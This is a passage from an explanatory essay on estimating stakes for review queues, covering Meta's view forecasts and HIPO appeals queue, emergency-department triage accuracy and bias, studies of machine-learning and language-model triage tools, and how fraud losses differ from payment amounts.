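| Less than 24 hours old | 0.451 | 0.824 |
| More than 24 hours old | 0.573 | 0.821 |

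Half of all forecasts missed the true count by more than 56.5 percent. However, a review queue depends on the order of posts, not on exact counts. If every forecast were half the true count, the error would be 50 percent, but the order would still be correct.

The rank correlation measures how well the model orders posts. If the paper's symbol has its usual meaning, Kendall's tau, the score of 0.821 means that the model orders about 91 percent of pairs correctly, compared with about 88 percent for SEISMIC, which scored 0.769. For posts under 1,000 views, the figure is about 86 percent. Part of that drop occurs because these posts have similar audience sizes, which makes them harder to rank. The model is therefore least reliable at sorting the posts most likely to end up in the low band.

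It is encouraging that the model did no worse on posts less than a day old, since early review prevents the most harm.

Neither measure is good at exposing forecasts that are far too low, the error that matters most for routing. A forecast ten times too low has a percentage error of 90 percent, and Post B's forecast, 10,000 times too low, would have an error of 99.99 percent, so percentage error hardly distinguishes a poor underestimate from a disastrous one. A forecast ten times too high, by contrast, has an error of 900 percent. Taking the median also hides rare disasters.

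The root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 2 million views overall and 98,000 for posts under 1,000 views, so at least a few forecasts for the smaller posts must have been far off. But this measure combines overestimates, which waste a reviewer's time, with underestimates, which can leave a harmful post up. A platform judging a reach model for routing would want to know how many of the posts that became very popular had forecasts below the cutoff for review.

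### How predictable is popularity?

Some of these errors may come from weak models, which can be improved, and some from chance, which no model can remove. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these two sources of error. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular websites, trained models on the first three weeks, and predicted retweets in the last week. The models could use only information available before a tweet began to spread.

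The content of a tweet and the past success of the link it contained together explained less than 5 percent of the variance in retweets. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained about 20 percent. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's earlier tweets raised this to 42 percent, or 48 percent for tweets with complete information. Further inputs added very little.

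A single crude input predicted almost as well as all the inputs together, which Martin and colleagues take as a sign that much of the remaining variance is chance. They concede that better inputs may be found. In their simulations of a network like Twitter, predictions could in theory be much better, but only if all content had about the same appeal and the forecaster knew that appeal almost exactly.

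They also cite an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, whose model explained only 34 percent of the variance among individual tweets. When the researchers averaged over groups of tweets, predicted sizes explained 98 percent of the variance in actual sizes. A reach score can therefore be well calibrated and still predict the reach of any one post poorly.

Forecasts improve a great deal once a post has started to spread. Martin and colleagues call using this early data "peeking" and object that it does not help anyone create a hit. This does not matter to moderators, who only want to know which posts are taking off. The drawback is that people have already seen the post by then.

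Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, used the first five shares of a Facebook photo to predict whether it would reach ten. They studied 150,572 public photos that had been shared at least five times. About half reached ten shares, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Their model was right 79.5 percent of the time. Using only the timing of the shares, it was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent using only the content of the photo.

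A model that is right four times out of five about whether a photo's shares will double still leaves the photo's final audience very uncertain. A photo with five shares has to double ten times to reach 5,120. In the data, about half of the photos that reached any given size later doubled, so only about one in 1,000 photos with five shares would get that far.

The researchers found that doubling became easier to predict as a photo spread. For example, it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. But the early shares were less useful for predicting which of the most successful photos would grow largest. This was much harder for photos with 1,000 to 2,000 shares than for those with 100 to 200. These results favor a system that keeps updating its forecasts over one that scores each post once.

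Cheng and colleagues also compared separate uploads of identical photos, which is a good test of how much sharing depends on content. Usually one or a few uploads got most of the shares. Given the early shares of ten uploads of the same photo, the model correctly identified the one that would be shared most about half the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing. A forecast based on the photo alone would have given all ten uploads the same score.

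They also found that predictions were right more than 80 percent of the time for photos posted by pages, but slightly under 70 percent of the time for those posted by ordinary users. Haimovich and colleagues tested their model only on posts by pages, so Meta's published accuracy figures are probably too high for posts by ordinary users.

Their mathematics also roughly shows when chance matters most. Even if the platform knew the current rate and α exactly, the final count would vary. This variation shrinks relative to the expected total as that total grows, but it increases if some views lead to far more exposure than others, with a share by a celebrity as the extreme case. A post's reach is therefore hard to forecast when it depends on whether one large account shares it, however good the model is.

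### Catching the rare viral post

Moderators care more about sudden, large growth than about doubling. In *Toward Early and Order-of-Magnitude Cascade Prediction in Social Networks*, Guo, Shaabani and colleagues (2016) tried to predict which posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, would grow from 50 reposts to 500. Only 200 of 13,285 posts did. The model found 52 percent of them, and 69 percent of the posts it flagged reached 500. That works out to about 104 posts caught, 96 missed and 47 false alarms.

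This was a strong result at the time for such a rare event, but it would be worrying as a routing rule, because nearly half of the viral posts would get no flag even after 50 people had reposted them. Accepting more false alarms could raise the share caught to 71 percent. A platform should usually make that trade, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Reviewers would also have had time to act on the flags, because viral posts took an average of 18 hours to reach 500 reposts.

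More recently, *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on threads from Bluesky and three Reddit communities, and added a new neural network that combines text, images, timing and the structure of replies. The models predicted measures such as the number of replies, participants and likes, not views, so the results are only a rough guide to reach.

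The network had the lowest average error on every target. On Reddit's Futurology community, its typical error for the number of participants was a factor of about 3.9 when it had only the original post. This fell to 3.2 after 30 minutes of discussion, 2.4 after 90 minutes and 1.9 after three hours. Likes were harder to predict, and on the Gaming community the typical error was still a factor of more than seven after 90 minutes. Errors also grew as the models predicted further ahead.

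Timing remains one of the most useful inputs, as it was in 2014. Without it, the network's error in predicting the number of participants rose by 21 percent. Images helped least, and text helped mainly in predicting likes. Sahu and colleagues also tried multimodal language models on the Bluesky threads, but these did worse than the specialized network in every comparison, even after training on the task.

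It is hard to tell how much the field has improved over these years because researchers keep changing the platform, the target and the measure of error. Martin and colleagues complained about this in 2016, and Sahu and colleagues make much the same complaint ten years later. Across the studies, though, a score computed at the moment of posting is a weak predictor, and adding even an hour or two of data on the post's growth makes it much better.

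### View forecasts in Meta's review queue

Meta has used a Hawkes forecast of future views to decide what its reviewers see. The forecast is one input to the integrity value, which Avadhanula and colleagues described in 2022 as (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant gives some protection against forecasts that are too low, but mainly for severe posts. Suppose it is 5,000. A post with a severity of 10 and a forecast of 200 views scores 52,000, while a post with a severity of 1 and a forecast of 20,000 scores 25,000. Without the constant, the scores would be 2,000 and 20,000, and the mild post would come first. If the forecast of 200 is far too low, the severe post is still near the front of the queue, but a mild post with the same forecast would score only 5,200.

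Because Meta ranks posts by how fast this value is changing, the long-range forecast matters less. In the Hawkes model, a post's expected future views fall at exactly its current rate of views. The two posts with 2,000 views an hour would therefore rank equally if their severity was the same, even though one has five times as many views to come. This is reasonable if a reviewer will get to both soon, but if the post reviewed second has to wait for days, the difference in α matters a lot. The constant has no rate of change, and the engineers do not explain how it affects this ranking.

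The August 2021 trial, with its 13 percent gain, compared two ways of estimating *severity* and did not test whether the view forecasts were right. The old method used a single model for all types of violation, and the new one combined many specialized risk models and adjusted their weights every five minutes. The engineers estimated that the old method would have needed about 780,000 more hours of human review a year to match the new one.

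The trial ran from August 9 to 20 and covered about 2.1 million reviews in many languages and regions. Meta dropped Dari, Pashto and Urdu partway through because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's capture of Kabul on August 15. Dropping them was reasonable for a controlled comparison, but it removed the markets where old viewing patterns were probably least reliable.

Later public accounts are less specific. Meta's cross-check page, updated in November 2024, still lists predicted reach among the criteria for a second review, but its section on "current" practices dates from 2021. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the 2021 formula now that it is handing more review to AI.

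The order of review is still in dispute. In September 2026, Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board had asked Meta to prioritize AI-generated content that users report. *Sudans Rapid Support Forces Video Captive OSB* (Global Freedom of Expression, 2024) describes an earlier case in which Facebook users reported a video from the war in Sudan shortly after it appeared, but Meta did not prioritize the reports for human review. One user appealed, and Meta closed the appeal without review. The case is not necessarily a failure of view forecasting, because severity and the likelihood of a violation also affect priority.

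### Finding posts that Meta removed by mistake

Platforms can also use reach forecasts to protect speech. If a moderator wrongly removes a post, the loss is greater when more people would have seen it. Meta uses a system called High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) to find such mistakes after removal, whereas cross-check reviews a post before Meta removes it.

*Mention of the Taliban in News Reporting* (Oversight Board, 2022) describes the HIPO queue, in which software gives each removed post a priority score based on factors including the sensitivity of the topic, the probability that the removal was a mistake, the identity of the account, and predicted reach. Reviewers work through the queue as far as their time allows, so a post with a low score may never get a second review.

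In January 2022, a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for women and girls in March. About 300 people viewed the post. Meta removed it for praising a terrorist organization, although its rules allow news reporting on such groups. Meta also recorded strikes against the page's administrator and restricted their use of features such as live video.

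The administrator appealed on January 21, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake as the first. The post then entered the HIPO queue, where nobody reviewed it. Meta told the Oversight Board this was because there were too few Urdu-speaking reviewers and other posts in the queue had higher priority scores. Fewer than 50 Urdu speakers worked on HIPO in mid-2022, and they had other review work. Meta admitted the error only after the Board chose the case, and restored the post on February 25.

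Meta did not specifically blame predicted reach, and with so few reviewers, even a higher score might not have been enough. But the case shows why reach is hard to estimate for a removed post. Once a post is removed, people stop seeing it, so there is no current rate to put into the Hawkes formula. The software has to work from the post's short history and the page's record.

Views also measure only part of the harm. The newspaper's administrator faced strikes and restrictions that would have been just as serious if nobody had seen the post. Meta's published criteria for cross-check include the severity of the penalty, but the list of HIPO factors Meta gave the Board does not mention severity. A newspaper with a small audience could therefore receive a heavy penalty and still have its case ranked low in the queue.

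The Oversight Board recommended that Meta examine whether the HIPO ranking should be more sensitive to news reporting, where wrongful removals appeared to be common. It also wanted Meta to assign more reviewers to the queue in all languages and clarify its instructions to moderators. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta agreed to explain that a news report may include positive statements about a banned group. That could prevent some wrongful removals, so fewer posts would depend on the ranking.

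Preventing a mistaken removal is especially valuable for news, because restoring a post late recovers very little of its audience. Even if α is as low as 0.02 per hour, a post gets more than 99 percent of its further views within ten days, and Meta restored the newspaper's post five weeks after the appeal.

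## Estimating how urgently a patient needs care

A platform can revise its reach forecast every few minutes as new views come in. An emergency department has less information. A triage nurse spends a few minutes with each arriving patient and assigns a level of urgency, which largely determines how soon a doctor sees that patient. This level is also a stakes score, but the nurse sets it by judgment rather than by formula.

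### The Emergency Severity Index

More than 70 percent of emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale that dates from 1998. Level 1 is the most urgent. To choose a level, the nurse works through up to four questions:

1. Does the patient need life-saving treatment right now? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the patient at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
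3. How many types of resources will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
4. If the answer points to level 3, are the vital signs dangerous? If so, the nurse considers level 2 instead.

Blood tests, electrocardiograms, X-rays and intravenous fluids count as resources, but tablets, crutches and simple wound care do not. Several blood tests count as one resource.

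Suppose a 62-year-old man who takes insulin for diabetes comes in feeling weak and lightheaded. He is alert and can walk, so he does not need life-saving treatment. The nurse does not consider him high-risk, although another nurse might, because of the insulin. She expects the doctor to order blood tests and an electrocardiogram, which count as two types of resources, and his vital signs are not alarming. She assigns level 3, and he sits in the waiting room. An hour later his blood test shows dangerously low sugar, and a doctor injects concentrated glucose.

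The nurse predicted that this man was in no great danger and that he would need two types of resources. Only the second prediction was right. The example also shows that the index has a weakness as a stakes score, because levels 3 to 5 mostly measure workload. A patient with a broken wrist who needs an X-ray and an intravenous painkiller is also level 3, so the index does not put the man with diabetes first.

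### Checking nurses' ratings against what happened next

In most studies of triage accuracy, experts reread patients' files or rate invented cases. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) instead compared nurses' ratings with the care patients later received. It used the records of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health system, from 2016 to 2020.

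Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first agreed on a list of treatments and events that show how ill a patient was. Life-saving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator or admitting them to intensive care, ranked highest. The same interventions later in the visit came next, along with certain other critical treatments. The team then defined *undertriage* as rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and *overtriage* as rating them as more urgent.

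| Level assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two types of resources and no critical intervention |
| 2 | A life-saving intervention within an hour | Fewer than two types of resources |
| 3 | Any critical intervention during the visit | Fewer than two types of resources |
| 4 | More than one type of resource, any listed intervention, or a hospital admission | No resources |
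| 5 | Any resource, listed intervention or admission | (not possible) |

Under these rules, the man with diabetes should have been level 2, because concentrated glucose counts as a critical treatment. Among the level 3 patients who needed a critical drug of this kind, about half needed concentrated glucose, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar medicine. To check the rules, clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's results, and their judgments matched 96 percent of those results.

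Nurses undertriaged 3.3 percent of visits and overtriaged 28.9 percent. The team considered the error clinically meaningful in only about a third of the undertriaged visits (57,794).

The 3.3 percent figure makes triage look safer than it is, because most emergency department patients are not critically ill, so nurses have few chances to miss a critical illness. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9 percent of the patients who needed a critical intervention. The other third were assigned levels 3 to 5, including some stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs. Nurses undertriaged 60.9 percent of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour. Most of these were at level 2, which still brings fairly quick care, but 4,014 were at levels 3 to 5.

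Undertriage rates varied threefold and overtriage rates 2.5-fold across the 21 departments, even though all belonged to one organization and used the same index. A hospital therefore cannot assume that published accuracy figures apply to its own nurses.

Sax and colleagues also looked at which patients nurses were more likely to misjudge, after adjusting for vital signs, hospital and other factors.

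| Patients | Compared with | Risk of undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | White patients | 18.5% higher |
| Black men | White women | 41.0% higher |
| Taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (another diabetes drug) | Not taking them | 30.3% higher |
| In intensive care in the past 30 days | Not in intensive care | 36.7% higher |
| Many chronic conditions | Few | 22.4% higher |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 18 to 29 | 34% lower |

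Men and people from poorer neighborhoods also had a higher risk of undertriage. But nurses were more likely to overtriage both groups too, along with Black patients and young adults. Errors in both directions make the ratings less informative for Black patients, which is harder to fix than consistently low ratings, which a hospital could correct by moving all Black patients up a little. Some of the overtriage may not be real, though, because the study infers it from how few tests a patient received. If doctors order too few tests for Black patients, correct ratings will look too high.

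Outcome data can miss a critically ill patient whom fast treatment saved, but judging by treatment still counts that patient as critically ill. However, if the doctors also miss the illness, the record shows no treatment and the nurse's low rating counts as correct. Other low ratings must have counted as wrong because the patient later got worse in a way no nurse could have foreseen. The results cover only version 4 of the index. Version 5, released in 2023, gives more guidance on levels 1 and 2 and on bias.

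### Training a model on ratings or on outcomes

Machine-learning triage models use much the same information as a triage nurse: age, vital signs, main complaint, medical history and how the patient arrived. Some models also read the nurse's notes. Developers must choose whether to train the model on the urgency levels that nurses assigned or on what later happened to the patients.

A model trained on the urgency levels nurses assign also learns their mistakes. If it perfectly copied the nurses in the Kaiser study, it would put a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or below and still score 100 percent when tested against nurses' ratings. A model that copied them less exactly might do slightly better than the nurses, because training averages out some of the differences between individuals. Those differences can be large. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial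 intelligence?* (2026), nurses gave children the same level as physicians in only 53.1 percent of cases.

A model trained on outcomes can learn that certain patients do worse than nurses expect. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, most of which predicted outcomes such as death or intensive care. One model from Singapore, based on 1.8 million records, used age and four vital-sign measurements to predict death within 2, 7 or 30 days.

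Outcomes can be poor proxies for urgency too. Someone with advanced cancer may die within 30 days whether or not a doctor sees them in the next hour, while someone with a severe allergic reaction will probably survive if treated at once. A model that predicts death could rank the cancer patient higher. Predicting whether a patient will need critical treatment is closer to what a triage nurse needs to know. Some models also use information that isn't available when a patient arrives. A Korean model in the same review predicted deterioration from 120 inputs, including laboratory results.

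Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, found four studies, published from 2018 to 2021, that compared outcome-trained models with conventional triage scales on the same adult patients. The studies were compared by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill as more urgent than one who did not, with ties counting as half. The models scored between 0.860 and 0.894, and the conventional scales between 0.740 and 0.797. On average, the models ranked about 87 of 100 such pairs correctly, compared with about 78 for the scales.

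That is a clear improvement, but part of it may come from the scales having only five levels. In the Kaiser study, 61.4 percent of patients were at level 3, so many pairs of patients would have tied. A model with a finer score can break those ties, which is useful in a crowded waiting room even if the model is no better at identifying the sickest patients.

### Effects on patients

Better ranking on old records does not show that patients do better when a hospital uses the model. All 14 studies in the review by Mohamed and colleagues were retrospective. Only five tested a model on data from elsewhere, and only three reported calibration, which matters if a hospital plans to set a cutoff such as "review everyone with a risk above 5 percent". One study showed a direct improvement in care, with fewer missed electrocardiograms.

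Ashour and colleagues estimate that triage by machine learning could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If that is right, the extra false alarms are worth accepting. However, these figures come from a calculation with assumed cutoffs and rates of illness, and the reviewers conclude that the evidence does not yet establish any benefit to patients.

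Some evidence comes from real use in primary care, where online tools advise people whether to see a doctor. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for prospective studies with real patients and found four. All four tested tools that used hand-written rules, so they provide little evidence about machine learning. Undertriage ranged from 2 to 17.2 percent, and none of the studies checked whether accuracy differed between groups of patients.

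These figures depend on how each study defines undertriage and safety. The Finnish study that found 17.2 percent undertriage also reported that 97.6 percent of the tool's ratings were safe. It counted a rating lower than the nurse's as unsafe only if the tool recommended self-care or non-urgent care for a patient the nurse considered urgent. The study that found 2 percent undertriage counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm.

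### Language models as triage nurses

General-purpose language models need no special training data, and anyone can ask one how urgent their symptoms are. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, February 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 patients who came to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. The models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and had to give an ESI level, choose a clinic and predict whether the hospital would admit the patient.

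The researchers compared the ESI levels with those the hospital's physicians had assigned, using weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A weighted kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
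| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

None of these models is current, and disagreeing with a physician is not always a mistake. The scores also leave out unusable answers, such as those that named a clinic that does not exist. DeepSeek had the best score but also the most unusable answers, at 9.6 percent, and a hospital would need a plan for patients whose answers were unusable.

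Overall, the models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. They also chose a clinic for each patient, and the options included the Shock Room, for the most critical patients, and Fast Track, for minor problems. Claude Sonnet 4 chose clinics best overall, but it scored only 0.185 for the Shock Room and 0.235 for Fast Track, compared with 0.872 for ophthalmology, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. It sent many of the Shock Room and Fast Track patients to internal medicine instead. It scored even lower, 0.018, for orthopedics, a clinic that isn't defined by severity.

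Another way to use a language model is to show it two patients at a time and ask who should go first, then combine the answers into a queue. This can go wrong if the model puts Ann before Bob, Bob before Carol, and Carol before Ann, because no queue fits all three answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with a coefficient of consistency:

consistency = 1 − (number of circular trios / largest possible number)

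The researchers also measured how much the final queue changed when they repeated the whole process. Of the three models they tested on emergency patients and on people in need of housing, Llama gave the fewest contradictory judgments within a run, but Qwen's queues changed least between runs. A hospital would have to check both kinds of consistency, and neither shows whether the order is medically right.

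### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by presenting each of these 60 vignettes in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. According to the paper's supplement, the tool used GPT-5 mini in its thinking mode.

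The tool had to choose one of four levels. For half of the vignettes, three physicians had agreed on a single correct answer.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | (not possible) | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | (not possible) |

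News reports focused on the last row, in which the tool undertriaged 52 percent of emergencies. That is 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios. The tool undertriaged a worsening asthma attack 28 times out of 32, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 5 times out of 32. When the researchers later tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), the tool got all 128 responses right. Across all six conditions, the undertriage rate would be 17 percent. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

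In the other headline result, reassurance from friends and family made a change in the rating much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This applies only to the borderline vignettes, for which the physicians had accepted two adjacent levels. The rating changed in 13.3 percent of those responses with reassurance and 3.3 percent without. These percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5, but the larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. Nearly all the changed ratings stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. In the clear cases, reassurance had no significant effect on undertriage.

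### OpenAI's reply and tests of newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI also told CNBC that it intends the tool for ongoing conversations, in which people can add details and ask further questions.

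The journal's reviewers had raised similar points. In the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper, one reviewer objects that the prompts do not resemble what a real patient would write, and that forcing the tool to pick a letter may hide advice it would otherwise have given. The same reviewer notes that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 independent tests if most of the variations make no difference.

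Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic variant of each vignette but varied the format. When a model answered in free text, two language models converted its main recommendation into one of the four levels.

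| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 20.8% |

On the basic variants, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four emergency vignettes, so the newer models' rate of 16.7 percent is not clearly better. In the original format, the newer models made errors only on the asthma case without test results.

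In free text, every undertriaged response still told the patient to see a doctor soon, and many added conditions. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get medical care today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe. The physician disagreed that the asthma case was an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating it. If the physician is right about the asthma case, 28 of the original 33 errors were not errors.

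In an earlier version of their paper, the researchers argued from a different set of cases that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. With the original vignettes, however, patient-style messages and free-text answers made the models slightly less accurate overall, and the researchers withdrew the general claim in the revised paper.

The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the format's effect is still a practical problem for routing, because a queue can't use advice such as "go to the emergency room if your ketones are high" until someone checks the ketones or software converts the advice into an urgency level. The free-text results show how much that conversion can understate the urgency.

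Real conversations may not go better, although OpenAI's reply implies they would. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which members of the public were given medical scenarios and decided what care to seek, using either a language model or their usual sources. The models judged the scenarios accurately on their own, but much less accurately when people described the symptoms to them. Some people left out important details, and others misread the advice.

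### Errors at the top and bottom of the scale

ChatGPT Health rated moderately urgent cases well but did badly with the most and least urgent ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the training data, which would pull ratings toward the middle. The low scores for the Shock Room and Fast Track in Thessaloniki fit this pattern.

A routing system's mistakes are worst at the top and bottom of the urgency scale, because these ratings determine which patients get immediate attention and which get none. A system can be accurate on average and still fail at both ends.

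The pattern does not hold in every study. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), six models recognized most emergencies, and their mistakes were mainly in choosing between routine appointments and home care. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, a far higher share than in real life. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026) summarizes a 2023 test in which ChatGPT's ratings were also poor overall, but it recognized very urgent cases better.

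If a tool misses emergencies by only one level, a lower cutoff can catch them. ChatGPT Health put every missed emergency in the 24–48 hour group, so a service that sent the top two levels to a nurse would have caught all 64 responses to emergency cases. The nurse would also have received nearly all the cases that really could wait a day or two. Lowering the cutoff would be much less useful with the ESI, because levels 1 to 3 covered 79 percent of the patients in the Kaiser study.

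### Warnings in the explanation but not in the rating

ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned dangers that its urgency ratings missed. In one asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis, it named the condition correctly, cited reassuring results such as normal potassium, and gave the same advice. It undertriaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when given laboratory results and in none without them, although the numbers are too small to show that the results caused the errors.

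*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a newer benchmark of respiratory questions published in November 2026, offers some evidence that the problem persists. It tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, which undertriaged 8, 16 and 22 percent of high-risk cases, respectively. ChatGPT-5.5 recognized all the warning signs in 44 of 50 high-risk responses but rated urgency acceptably in only 42, so at least two responses listed every warning sign and still got the urgency wrong. Each of the other two models gave at least three such responses.

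The tool's stated confidence would not have revealed these errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that ChatGPT Health's confidence averaged 79.3 percent when it was right and 76.1 percent when it was wrong. When they compared responses to the same vignette, confidence did not predict accuracy. Routing the least confident cases to a nurse would have selected cases almost at random.

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, but this safeguard was unreliable too. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which are irrelevant to suicide risk. Across seven such scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes.

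A hospital or company could use software to compare the explanation with the rating and send a case to a nurse if the explanation mentions ketoacidosis or respiratory failure but the rating is below emergency. This would have caught many of the missed emergencies in the January test. It would also flag answers that mention a danger but correctly rule it out, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

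## Estimating how much money a transaction will lose

A bank knows the exact amount of a payment before the money leaves, whereas the size of an audience or the severity of an illness has to be estimated. Much of the research on fraud detection therefore treats the amount as the loss, but the final loss can be a small fraction of the amount or hundreds of times larger.

### Why the amount is not the loss

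Banks get some stolen money back. When a customer disputes a card payment, the bank can often reclaim the money from the merchant's side through a *chargeback*. Suppose a bank recovers 95 percent of disputed card payments and 10 percent of fraudulent instant transfers. A fraudulent card payment of €8,000 then costs the bank €400, and a fraudulent transfer of €2,000 costs it €1,800. Investigators who review the largest payments first would check the card payment before the transfer, even though the bank loses more on the transfer.

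The merchant still loses the other €7,600 through the chargeback, perhaps after shipping the goods. A bank that counts only its own losses will give such frauds low priority, so it has to decide whose losses the stakes score should include.

Later payments can make the loss much larger than the amount. In an investment scam, a customer might send €200 to a fake trading site, see invented profits and send more. If one in four victims goes on to send another €40,000, the average loss is

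€200 + 0.25 × €40,000 = €10,200,

or 51 times the first payment. The bank will get another chance to intervene when the larger payments arrive, which lowers the value of reviewing the first one. But by then the customer has paid this recipient before, and that usually makes a payment look safer.

A thief who has stolen a customer's password can take money without persuading the customer to send it. The thief might first send €50 to check that the password works. If the account holds €12,000, and the bank lets the test through and the thief then empties the account, the loss is 240 times the payment an investigator could have stopped. A daily transfer limit would reduce the possible loss, so the bank needs to know the balance and the limit as well as the payment amount.

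### A separate threshold for every payment

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, built a fraud model in which each payment has its own costs. They assume the following:

| Bank's decision | Cost if the payment is genuine | Cost if it is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 0 | The amount |
| Treat it as fraud | Fixed cost | Fixed cost |

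The fixed cost covers investigating the payment and contacting the customer, which the bank has to do whether or not its suspicion is right. As with any decision about human review, the bank should act when the expected loss is greater than the cost of acting:

probability of fraud × amount > fixed cost,

or, dividing both sides by the amount, when

probability of fraud > fixed cost / amount.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, even if that means treating a case as something it probably isn't. Höppner and colleagues apply this to a €1,000 payment with a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through has an expected loss of €100, while acting on it costs perhaps €10, so the bank should act even though nine out of ten such payments are genuine.

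With a fixed cost of €10, the thresholds are:

| Amount | Act if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| €5 | Never |
| €20 | 50% |
| €100 | 10% |
| €1,000 | 1% |
| €10,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is a problem because the rule ignores any payment under €10, even when the bank is certain that it is fraudulent. One of the paper's two data sets covers European card payments over two days in September 2013. About a third of the frauds in it were for less than €1.10, and the rule would let all of these through. Some of them were probably tests of stolen cards.

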